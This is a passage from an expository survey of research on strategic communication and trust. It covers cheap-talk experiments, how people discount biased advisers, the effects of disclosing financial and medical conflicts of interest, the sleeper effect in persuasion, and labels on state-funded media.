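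*Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer 2010) tracked speakers' eyes for direct evidence of how they think. The states, messages and actions ran from 1 to 5, and the speaker wanted an action 0, 1 or 2 above the state. Speakers looked much less at the listener's payoffs than at their own, although they needed the listener's payoffs to predict the response. They also looked disproportionately at the payoffs for the true state, as a speaker at a low level of strategic reasoning would.

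Speakers' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. This could reflect guilt or the mental effort of deceiving, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. Messages and eye movements together predicted the true state about twice as often as equilibrium play would allow. Listeners with access to both would have earned 16 to 21% more.

In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) repeated this game in Taiwan without focusing on eye tracking, and again found that speakers revealed more than equilibrium predicts. When the same people played a simpler version with three states, play came closer to equilibrium. This favors limited reasoning over a dislike of lying as the explanation, since a dislike of lying shouldn't depend on the number of states.

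Other attempts to weigh the two causes have had similar results. Blume, Lai and Lim report that Daniel Wood estimated from his experiment that both honesty and limited reasoning mattered, but that limited reasoning mattered more. Lafky, Lai and Lim found in 2022 that most of the truthful messages in their strategic game were best replies to what the speakers believed about their opponents. A speaker who expects disbelief or overcorrection may do best to tell the truth, and an observer could mistake this strategy for a commitment to honesty.

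### Missing what a message gives away

Listeners may also fail to connect what a speaker says with what he knows. In Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's theory of this mistake, people underestimate how much others' behavior depends on their private information.

In an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters, as the survey describes it, a leader knows whether the return on a joint project is low, intermediate or high, and she wants the follower to contribute unless it is low. The follower will do what she wants only while he can't tell intermediate from high. When leaders could send only precise messages, they often claimed that an intermediate return was high. When vague messages were available, they used those for intermediate returns and told the truth about the others. A vague message therefore revealed that the return was intermediate, but followers did not infer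 this, so leaders had no reason to stop using vague messages.

On its own, this mistake would make listeners respond too little to what speakers say, so it cannot explain why buyers overpaid. It can still help speakers convey more information, because they have less reason to exaggerate when listeners respond less, as with Moreno de Barreda's uncertain listeners. Cai and Wang list Eyster and Rabin's theory among those that can predict more communication than the standard equilibrium.

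### Whether practice helps

Cai and Wang had 32 people play 31 rounds at d = 4 and found no movement toward babbling. Between the first five rounds and the last six, the correlation between messages and states rose from 0.24 to 0.34, and the correlation between actions and messages rose from 0.50 to 0.56. Listeners learned the true state after every round, so they could have noticed that they were overshooting.

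Each player saw only their own results, however. An earlier experiment by Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong and colleagues had people play 60 rounds and showed them how the speakers as a group had behaved. Cai and Wang report that speakers in that experiment became more sophisticated and listeners less gullible.

Even so, listeners still trusted speakers to some extent. In one of the games that Blume, Lai and Lim describe from that study, some speakers would have gained by posing as another type, so the honest type cannot prove itself in any equilibrium. The honest type still got its favorite action every time in the last five of forty rounds, because the others posed too rarely to discredit it. These players had begun with twenty rounds in which everyone's interests agreed, which may have taught them to trust.

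In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two speakers with private biases advised one listener. Both exaggerated more and more as the game went on, until communication broke down. Listeners still did surprisingly well by averaging the two messages.

Practice thus seems to help people discount biased speakers when they can see how speakers behave in general or when exaggeration becomes obvious. It does little for someone who sees only separate encounters, which is how most people deal with salesmen.

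### Newspaper endorsements

Elections offer a test outside the laboratory, because many readers know which way their newspaper leans. Suppose a left-leaning paper endorses the Democrat nine times in ten when she is the better candidate for a reader, and seven times in ten when she isn't. If the reader starts undecided, an endorsement of the Democrat raises his belief that she is better only from 50% to

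0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%.

If the paper endorses the Republican, his belief that the Republican is better rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. An endorsement against the paper's leaning is more informative, just as the roofer's "minor" was more informative to the owner than "major".

Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that readers discounted endorsements from biased newspapers in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They used surveys of which newspaper people read and how they planned to vote, comparing answers from before and after the newspaper published its endorsement. Readers became more likely to support the endorsed candidate, but an endorsement of the Democrat had less effect when it came from a left-leaning newspaper than from a neutral or right-leaning one. Likewise, an endorsement of the Republican had less effect when it came from a right-leaning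 newspaper. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008), predictable endorsements changed the preferences of less than 1% of voters, while surprising ones changed those of up to 3%.

The study shows that voters discount in the right direction, but it can't show whether they discount by the right amount, because nobody knows how much an endorsement should be worth to a given reader. Part of the gap might also arise simply because many of a left-leaning paper's readers already plan to vote for the Democrat, leaving fewer to win over.

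### What is left of the assumption

People who know a speaker is biased discount what he says, and they discount it more when the bias is larger. In the one game where the size of the error can be measured, listeners as a group discounted too little, though they varied widely. Of the 32 listeners in the longest session, eleven mostly ignored the speaker, nine responded to him about as well as possible, and three mostly believed him. A speaker who addresses many people at once can profit from those who believe him even if most are not fooled.

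The speaker's strategy also mattered in Cai and Wang's game at d = 4, although in equilibrium no message there does better than any other. Against the listeners in the experiment, the best strategy was to name a high number every time, and a speaker who did so would have earned more than twice as much as a truthful one. Speakers could send only numbers, so the experiment did not test how much eloquence could have added.

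## Does it help when financial advisers and doctors disclose their conflicts?

Cai and Wang told their listeners exactly how far the speaker's interests differed from their own. Clients and patients rarely know that much about their advisers. The usual remedy is a rule that makes advisers reveal who pays them. Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes such a rule, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011).

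Disclosure may not help, because listeners who know about a conflict of interest may not discount the advice correctly, and advisers may change their advice once they have disclosed the conflict.

### Conflicted advice about investments

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested what advisers with a conflict of interest recommend. They trained people to pose as clients with different portfolios and sent them to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that suited the adviser, such as chasing recent high returns. Others ran against the adviser's interests, such as a set of index funds, which copy the market and charge very low fees. Index funds earn a seller little commission, according to Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012), which places the advisers in the Boston area.

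In the audit, advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio. *Conflicts of interest in the investment industry*, by ideas42, a research group that worked on the audit, estimates that such conflicts cost Americans $17 billion a year and lower returns by an average of 1%. If that means one percentage point a year, $10,000 invested for 30 years would grow to $43,000 at 5% instead of $57,000 at 6%.

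The audit can't show whether the advisers knew their advice was bad. An adviser who believes in expensive funds recommends the same ones as an adviser who wants the fee, so a client looking for signs of dishonesty may find none.

It also doesn't show how far real clients discount such advice. *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) measured this for securities analysts, who rate shares for investors. Some analysts work for a bank that is also the share's underwriter, meaning the company pays the bank to sell its shares to the public. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites figures showing that "buy" ratings outnumbered "sell" ratings by about six to one in the early 1990s and by fifty to one at the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it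 still rated it "buy" or "strong buy".

Malmendier and Shanthikumar separated large trades on the New York Stock Exchange, which mostly come from institutions, from small ones, which mostly come from individuals. After an analyst's "strong buy" rating, large traders bought. After a "buy" they did nothing unusual, and after a "hold" they sold. They discounted good ratings further when the analyst had ties to the underwriter. Small traders bought after a "buy", did nothing after a "hold" and reacted the same way whether or not the analyst had such ties. Malmendier and Shanthikumar report that small traders earned abnormally low returns as a result.

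The blog Overcoming Bias turned this into a rule for small investors: read "strong buy" as "buy", "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell", and go a step lower if the analyst has ties to those selling the share. The size of a trade is only a rough guide to who made it. But underwriting ties are public, so the small traders who ignored them probably did so more because they weren't in the habit of using such information than because they lacked it.

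### Doctors and drug companies

The US government's Open Payments database lists what drug and device companies give to individual doctors. In 2016, Colette DeJong and colleagues compared its first five months of records with the same doctors' prescriptions for patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a branded drug prescribed it more often than doctors who had accepted none. Their odds of choosing it over similar drugs were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for an antidepressant.

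This is a correlation, and it would look the same if the lunches had changed nobody's mind, because sales representatives have good reason to buy lunch for doctors who already like the drug.

Doctors also rely on conflicted sources, since much of what they know about new drugs comes from trials that the manufacturer paid for. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain note in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure* that almost all medical journals require authors to disclose such ties. Most physicians say they would discount findings from a conflicted source, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*.

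In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues tested how disclosing a drug trial's funder affects doctors' willingness to prescribe the drug. They sent internists summaries of trials of invented drugs, and 269 replied. The summaries varied at random in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a company, the government's National Institutes of Health or no funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. This difference was about as large for rigorous trials as for less rigorous ones.

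Discounting careful and sloppy trials equally because a company funded them seems too crude. A careful trial is close to verifiable evidence, so its funder should matter less. Some discount is still reasonable, because companies choose which trials to run. These doctors may sometimes discount too much, unlike the small investors, who discounted too little.

### Coins in a jar

None of these studies shows how disclosure affects the person giving the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with an experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail. The experimenters divided 147 Carnegie Mellon University students into advisers and estimators. The task was to estimate the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06.

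For each jar, the steps were as follows.

1. The adviser examined the jar closely. He also knew that it held between $10 and $30.
2. He wrote down a suggested value for the estimator, and the experimenters shuffled the anonymous slips and handed them out.
3. The estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and wrote down her own estimate.
4. The adviser wrote down what he really thought the jar was worth, and could earn a bonus for being accurate. The gap between this figure and his suggestion measures how much he exaggerated.

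An estimator guessed how much money a jar held. She earned $5.00 if she came within 50 cents, less for larger errors, and nothing if she was more than $5 off. Some advisers were paid on the same scale for her accuracy. The others earned more the further she overshot, up to $5.50 if her estimate was more than $5 too high. If a jar held $20 and she said $22.75, she earned $2.50 and a conflicted adviser earned $4.00. If she said $26, she earned nothing and he earned $5.50.

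Half of the conflicted advisers' slips carried a warning in large bold type that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator's estimate was, and the other half had no warning.

| Average per jar | Adviser's pay rewards accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
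| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

The warning made estimators more suspicious. Their estimates averaged $6.02 below the suggestion, compared with $3.35 without a warning. But the suggestions were $4.00 higher, so the estimates rose by $1.33. That rise could be due to chance. The estimators' errors also increased, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The larger errors cut their earnings by about a fifth, although the difference in earnings narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance.

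The jars held $18.16 on average, and the estimates of those who saw the warning averaged almost exactly that, though individually they were further off. This happened because people tended to underestimate the jars. Even advisers with no reason to mislead valued the $27.06 jar at $18.39, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators toward the true value. Cain therefore also measured errors against the unconflicted advisers' own valuations. On that measure, the average error was $3.41 without a conflict, $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

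A second experiment in the dissertation deals with this problem by using houses near the university, whose prices people could estimate fairly well. The four houses had sold for $175,000 to $200,384. The 261 participants worked in fixed pairs for four rounds, and advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 on average when they did not disclose their pay and $255,000 when they did. Estimators' guesses rose from $221,000 to $230,000, which again could be chance, but their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a house, compared with $1.86 for estimators with unconflicted advisers.

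In both experiments, the estimators learned the true values partway through but did no better afterwards. Cain warns against concluding that disclosure generally does harm. He expects it to help people who know from experience how much to discount, such as institutional investors. This is consistent with how the large traders behaved.

### Why the advice gets worse and the discount falls short

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more. One is strategic. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice exaggerates more to make up for it, as the roofer did when he expected the owner to knock $1,200 off his figure.

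The other reason is what they call moral licensing. Many advisers feel guilty about misleading a client, but less so once they think the client has been warned. In terms of Kartik's model, disclosure reduces the penalty a speaker bears for making false claims, so the listener learns less from him even if she understands his motives perfectly. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies of both mechanisms.

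Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to get them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference, even though accuracy improved their chances of winning a $100 prize.

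Cain also describes a mock trial that Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne ran in 1999. When the plaintiff's lawyer asked for between $15 million and $50 million, the median award was $15 million. When the lawyer asked for between $50 million and $150 million, the median was $50 million. The award rose with the request even though everyone knows which side a plaintiff's lawyer is on, and the judge had told the jurors that the lawyer's recommendation was not evidence.

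People in these experiments seem to start from the speaker's number and adjust until the answer feels reasonable, rather than asking what the speaker would have said if the truth had been different. This leaves their answers too close to that number. A warning may lead them to adjust further, but it gives no indication of how far.

### Advice that people trust less and follow more

Disclosure can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers in Pittsburgh and in Durham, North Carolina. In each pair, an adviser saw the prizes for two die rolls and recommended one to a chooser, who then saw the prizes too and picked a roll. Each roll paid a different prize for each number. Roll A offered better prizes, and 98% of people in a trial run preferred it. In the conflicted groups, advisers won something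 only if the chooser picked roll B.

When advisers had no conflict, 93% of choosers took roll A. Most advisers with a conflict recommended roll B, the worse choice. In some pairs, the adviser had to write out that he would get nothing unless the chooser took roll B. The table shows how many choosers followed the bad advice.

| Setting | Conflict not disclosed | Adviser discloses the conflict |
|---|---|---|
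| Adviser watches, top prize $20 | 53% | 81% |
| Adviser watches, top prize $50 | 36% | 82% |
| Only the adviser knows one prize in each roll | 64% | 87% |
| Adviser leaves before the chooser decides | 15% | 59% |
| Adviser watches, chooser can reconsider later: first choice | 28% | 88% |
| Adviser watches, chooser can reconsider later: final choice | 28% | 50% |

The choosers understood the warning, since they trusted the advice less after a disclosure and still rated roll A as the better one. But they also said that they wanted to help the adviser and that refusing him would be uncomfortable. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, whom people may cross the street to avoid but find hard to refuse face to face. After a disclosure, the client knows that the adviser will lose money if she says no, and he knows that she knows.

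The effect of disclosure depends on who makes it and on whether the adviser knows that the chooser has been told. When the experimenters, rather than the adviser, told the chooser about the conflict, compliance fell from 84% to 52%, with no significant change in trust. In a further experiment, 92% complied when the adviser disclosed the conflict himself. When the chooser learned of it from her instructions and knew that the adviser was aware of this, 72% complied. When she knew that he was not aware of it, 47% did. She was then like the car buyer who had secretly seen the seller's commission sheet. In theory that secret made little difference, but the choosers found it easier to ignore an adviser who was unaware that they knew about his conflict.

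Choosers may have complied partly out of kindness, since they gave up only a better chance at a gift card. Sah and colleagues reply that choosers who received a disclosure in the first experiment liked their advisers less and were less pleased with their choice. Many also switched as soon as the adviser had left. Raising the top prize to $50 didn't reduce compliance after disclosure, although much more is at stake in a decision about surgery or a pension. The cheap-talk models leave out this kind of influence because their listeners care only about their own results.

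Rejecting advice after a disclosure can also look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments, three of them based on imagined medical visits, in which people who had been told of an adviser's conflict worried that rejecting the advice would suggest they distrusted the adviser.

The first Pittsburgh experiment also gives some evidence of moral licensing. If the chooser took roll B, the adviser could pick either roll for himself. Only 33% of the advisers who had hidden their conflict picked roll A, perhaps because they wanted to believe in their own recommendation, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it. A similar difference in the second experiment was too small to rule out chance.

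Having a third party make the disclosure can reduce the pressure on clients, as can letting them decide away from the adviser, with time to reconsider and an impersonal way to say no. These measures don't remove the pressure completely. Even after the adviser had left, 59% of choosers who had received a disclosure took the worse roll, compared with 15% of those who had not.

### Advisers who would rather have nothing to disclose

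In all these experiments, advisers could not avoid their conflicts. Many real advisers can; a doctor, for example, can turn down a company's lunch. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) compared the two situations in *Nothing to Declare*. The adviser knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled. The client saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if she estimated the number filled to within 10.

When the adviser could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired again. With disclosure, his advice was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 without it, and the clients' estimates were 100 dots too high, compared with 14.

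In the next experiment, the adviser could choose to be paid $5 if the client's estimate was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When nobody would learn of the choice, 63% of advisers took the conflicted scheme. When they had to disclose it, only 33% did. The advice was then 8 dots too high on average, compared with 62 when the choice was secret, and clients' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most gave ethical reasons for refusing.

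Disclosure worked here by leading more advisers to refuse conflicts, so clients didn't need to be good at discounting biased advice. A third experiment let advisers choose whether to disclose. With no disclosure, 39% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. The voluntary result is close to unravelling, in which silence looks so bad that people prefer to show a clean record. But the experimenters told clients whenever an adviser had stayed silent, which rarely happens in real life.

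Disclosure laws give some idea of whether this happens outside the laboratory. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, summarize several studies of payments to doctors. In states that post such payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more. The federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment, but companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors. Doctors seem to have given up the money only when they had little to gain from it.

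A Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of branded antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins (cholesterol drugs). Prescriptions of the generic versions also fell, so doctors can't simply have switched to cheaper equivalents, and it is unclear whether their patients were better off.

Deck and Tracy also ran an experiment with coin jars, in which advisers had to compete for clients and protect a reputation. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make conflicts worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers face competition. Sah and colleagues cite experiments in which sanctions, or repeated dealings between the same two people, reduced the bias in advice after disclosure.

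Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are skeptical of the more favorable results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A biased doctor usually believes what he says. This is a fair objection to experiments where disclosure helped clients discount biased advice, but it applies less to *Nothing to Declare*, where disclosure helped by leading advisers to refuse the conflict.

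### What patients do with a disclosure

In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) tested disclosure on 1,903 patients with appointments at the outpatient clinics of a large American academic hospital in 2015 and 2016. Each patient was due to see a doctor who had received more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. The researchers randomly chose which patients to mail a written disclosure.

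The letters taught patients about their doctors' financial ties but made no significant difference to how much patients trusted the doctor or the hospital. It didn't matter whether the letter stressed the risks or the benefits of such ties.

The government was already publishing such payments online, so the letters' effect on knowledge suggests that few patients had looked them up. It is harder to tell why trust held steady. Patients may have thought the payments were harmless, or that their own doctor was an exception. *The Burden of Disclosure* cites a 1998 survey in which many patients accepted that gifts might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine that their own doctor was affected.

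A disclosure can make a speaker more persuasive. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and were more persuaded by him. The effect weakened when readers thought about what the disclosure meant. A patient might likewise assume, sometimes correctly, that a company pays only the best doctors.

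### Removing the conflict instead

Clients face much less social pressure when they learn of a conflict from someone other than the adviser, before they meet him. A public database informs the few who consult it in this way, but it does not tell them how much to discount the advice, which was the hard part for the estimators and the small investors.

Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues for policies that resolve conflicts instead of only revealing them. Some financial rules have moved in that direction. From the end of 2012, Britain banned fund companies from paying advisers commission for new investment recommendations to ordinary clients. In 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to disclose their conflicts and firms to end sales contests and quotas tied to selling particular securities over short periods.

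Such rules can deal with financial conflicts more easily than with biases that come from an adviser's own beliefs. A hospital can pay a surgeon a salary so that he earns nothing extra by operating, but he may still recommend surgery because it is the treatment he knows and believes in.

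## Can a distrusted source still change minds?

Most patients who learn that a company pays their doctor still trust the doctor, but some sources, such as an enemy government's newspaper, start with almost no trust. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how much such sources can still persuade. They asked students in a history course at Yale University to rate a list of sources, and five days later gave them a booklet of four short articles on current controversies, each with its source named at the end. Some booklets attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build a nuclear submarine to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others attributed the same text to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of the students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

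Sixty-one students answered questions before reading, right after and four weeks later. The net change in opinion is the share of cases in which a student moved toward the article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net change in opinion, right after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change in opinion, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |
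| Factual questions answered correctly, right after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual questions answered correctly, four weeks later | 64.5% | 66.7% |

At first, the trusted sources changed more than three times as many opinions as the distrusted ones, but after four weeks they had no advantage. The students had learned the facts equally well from both, so distrust had only made them reluctant to agree, and that reluctance wore off.

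The experiment had no group that read nothing, so some of the later change in opinion might have happened anyway. The sample was also small, with 61 students from one class.

### Why a message might gain influence

Hovland had seen something similar during the Second World War, when he, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The film had a larger effect on some opinions after nine weeks than after five days. They named this delayed gain the sleeper effect, and suggested that people forget the source of a message sooner than its content.

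Simply forgetting the source doesn't explain the Yale results well, because more than half of the students could still name it after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss proposed that the link between message and source weakens. On this account, a reader recalls the argument when the topic comes up without thinking of *Pravda*, although she could name it if asked.

Later researchers had trouble finding the sleeper effect. In a 1973 review, *The Sleeper Effect*, Capon and Hulbert concluded that it appears only under restrictive conditions. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald tested for it seven times, with 656 people, and never found that a distrusted source gained influence over time. They found only that trusted sources lost influence while distrusted ones had little influence to lose, which ordinary forgetting explains.

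Gruder and colleagues (1978), in *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect*, replied that a fair test has to meet four requirements.

1. The message must persuade people when they have no reason to distrust it.
2. The reason for distrust must at first cancel that effect completely.
3. People must later stop connecting the reason with the message.
4. They must do so while they still remember enough of the message for it to move them.

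Gruder's team found the effect when an experiment met these requirements and did not find it otherwise.

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 16 computer-controlled experiments and repeated Gruder's. The computer experiments included 26 tests for the sleeper effect, and five found a significant one. In four of those five, readers learned about the source after reading the message.

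In the repeat, students read an article against the four-day work week and underlined its main points. They also saw an editor's note stating that new research had proved the article's conclusion false. Students who saw the note after a 1,000-word article at first had about the same opinions as students who had read nothing on the subject. Six weeks later, in what seemed to be an unrelated telephone survey, they had moved toward the article's position. Students who saw the note before the article did not shift in this way. Only 8.4% of those interviewed could say what was in the note.

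Pratkanis and colleagues explain this by treating the article and the note as two opposing messages. A reader who sees the note last gives it a lot of weight at first, but its influence fades faster than the article's. If she sees it first, she is more likely to argue with the article as she reads, and her doubts become part of what she remembers.

### How large the effect is

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. It measured opinion change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

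| Who read what | Change in agreement between the first and the later test |
|---|---|
| Message with a trusted source | −0.21 |
| Message with any reason for distrust | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| Reason for distrust came after the message, and readers were able and motivated to think about it | about +0.25 |
| The reason was a note disowning the message | +0.22 |
| The reason was a distrusted source | +0.02 |

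A sleeper effect occurs when a distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time. There is no general sleeper effect, because on average people who had a reason to distrust the message moved no further toward its position over time than people who had read nothing. The effect does appear among people who had read the message more than once, knew the subject or had a personal stake in it. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move a typical reader past about 10% of the group.

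The last two rows matter most for a speaker whose motives are known from the start. The effect appeared when people learned afterwards that a message was wrong, but hardly at all when they distrusted its source. Even when a distrusted source was named after the message, the gain was only 0.09, which could be chance. Most of the notes saying a message was wrong also came after it, so timing accounts for part of the difference. The passage of time therefore does little to help an openly hostile speaker persuade people.

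A persuader may not need to be trusted to change minds. Where Kumkale and Albarracín could compare readers with people who had seen no message, the readers agreed with the message 0.19 standard deviations more right after reading it, while they still knew why they should distrust it. At the later test, the gap was 0.30. Distrust reduced persuasion without removing it, although most of these readers were university students, and most of the topics did not affect them much.

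### Incompetent, dishonest or biased

Hovland and Weiss's distrusted sources had little in common. *Pravda* served a hostile government, one newspaper columnist strongly opposed labor unions, and another wrote movie gossip. The gossip columnist changed slightly more opinions about the future of movie theaters than *Fortune* magazine did, though the difference could easily be chance. *Pravda* at first produced no net change in opinion.

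In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (2020), Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty found that people distinguish a biased source from a dishonest one, and that bias lowers credibility even when people consider the source honest and expert. A grandfather who calls his granddaughter the best pianist in her school may be sincere and know a lot about music, but still be biased.

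A rational listener would treat these faults differently. Suppose an owner thinks her roof needs about $5,000 of work and someone tells her it needs $8,000.

- If he is incompetent, his error could go either way, so she should move only a little from her own figure.
- If he is honest and competent but always sees $1,200 too much damage, she can subtract $1,200 and rely on the rest.
- If he is lying and she doesn't know what he wants, she has nothing to subtract and should ignore him.

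A bias is the easiest fault to correct for if the listener knows its size. This works when the speaker's judgment is biased, but not when the speaker exaggerates on purpose, as the roofer does.

Wallace and colleagues also found, in a companion paper, that people expect a biased source to stay on one side and a dishonest one to say whatever suits it at the time. They are therefore more surprised when a biased source changes position than when a dishonest one does.

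### Statements against interest

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this kind of surprise in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). They distinguished two biases that a listener may expect in a speaker. Knowledge bias means that the speaker's background has given him a one-sided view of the facts, while reporting bias means that he knows the facts but tells his audience what it wants to hear.

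In one experiment, people read a politician's speech accusing a company of polluting a river. Some were told that he had a background in business or was addressing supporters of business, so they expected him to defend the company. Others were led to expect him to attack it. The speech changed more opinions among readers who had expected a defense, and they considered the speaker less biased. They seem to have reasoned that if neither his background nor his audience explained what he said, the evidence probably did.

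A distrusted source can still change minds by arguing against its own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people a newspaper interview with a convicted criminal. He persuaded them when he argued for stronger courts, but not when he argued for weaker ones.

Listeners have good reason to believe a distrusted source that speaks against its own interest, just as a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Republican is more informative than its endorsement of a Democrat. But this works only if the statement does go against the speaker's interest. A hostile speaker can concede a minor point to win trust on a major one, much as the enemy in Sobel's example gave correct tips on the $100 bets. The listener therefore needs to consider how much the speaker gave up by conceding.

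### Recognizing an attempt to persuade

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) describes how people learn to recognize and respond to persuasion. According to the model, a listener draws on what she knows about the topic, the speaker and persuasion itself, including the tactics people use and why. Recognizing a tactic changes what it means to her. For example, a customer who thinks a shop assistant is flattering her to make a sale no longer takes the remark as a sincere compliment.

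People don't always connect flattery with the flatterer's motive. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people judged a flattering salesperson less sincere when his motive was obvious or when they had attention to spare. Those who were busy with something else tended to miss a less obvious motive.

Warning people in advance can make a persuader less effective. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told some high school students ten minutes ahead that a speaker would argue against letting teenagers drive. Others got two minutes' notice or none. The longer the notice, the less the talk persuaded them, apparently because they had used the time to think of objections.

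Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined many such experiments in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003). People who received a warning before the message were generally less persuaded than people who received none. But when researchers measured opinions between the warning and the message, people had often shifted toward the speaker's position, mainly on subjects they cared little about. Wood and Quinn suggest that these people wanted to avoid looking gullible, and agreeing in advance meant that the speaker could not be said to have won them over.

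Warnings thus work best when people care about the subject and have time to prepare. This fits the experiments on the sleeper effect, in which the delayed gain in persuasion was smaller when people had an early reason to distrust the source. But thinking up objections doesn't ensure that people discount a message correctly, since they may reject the persuader's good arguments along with the bad ones.

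### Broadcasters with a declared allegiance

The Russian government funds RT, a television network and website for foreign audiences. Social media companies have recently begun labeling such outlets, which allowed researchers to test whether stating a speaker's allegiance reduces their influence.

In *Questioning More* (2021), Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter showed RT's material to Americans in a survey experiment. Support for the United States giving up its role as a cooperative global leader rose by 10 to 20 percentage points among both Democrats and Republicans. The effect persisted when the researchers told respondents that the Russian government financed RT. The material did not change their opinions of American domestic politics or of the Russian government.

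Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross found a more favorable result for labels in 2020, using an RT video that contained misinformation about elections. A label stating who funded RT could counteract the video's effect, but only if it was prominent enough for viewers to notice. If viewers miss the label, an experiment can't test whether people discount a source they know to be biased.

Labels can also reveal what readers had no way of knowing. Jason Arnold, Alexandra Reckendorf and Amanda Wintersieck (2021) attached notices to posts from accounts that hid their identity, such as a notice that Twitter had identified the account as belonging to the Russian government. These notices could make people less likely to believe and share the posts. Unlike readers who already knew about RT, readers who took the author for a fellow citizen had a mistaken belief to correct.

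Evidence on what people share outside experiments is less certain. Fan Liang, Qinfeng Zhu and Gabriel Miao Li compared some 49,000 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts before and after Twitter labeled such accounts in August 2020. People shared the tweets, especially the political ones, less after the labels appeared. But Twitter stopped recommending these accounts at the same time, so fewer people may have seen their tweets.

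The audience's starting opinions matter too. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas (2018) studied parts of Ukraine where terrain and distance from transmitters allowed some households to receive Russian television but not others nearby. Russian television raised the vote for pro-Russian parties in 2014. It was most effective among people who already leaned toward Russia and sometimes had the opposite effect on those who leaned toward the West. Viewers knew whose channels they were watching, but those who leaned toward Russia had less reason to think its interests conflicted with their own.

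A label's effect may also fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on false news, considers the sleeper effect because a reader may see the same story again without its warning. According to its title, the warnings "help briefly, but bias returns with time".

### What a rational listener would keep

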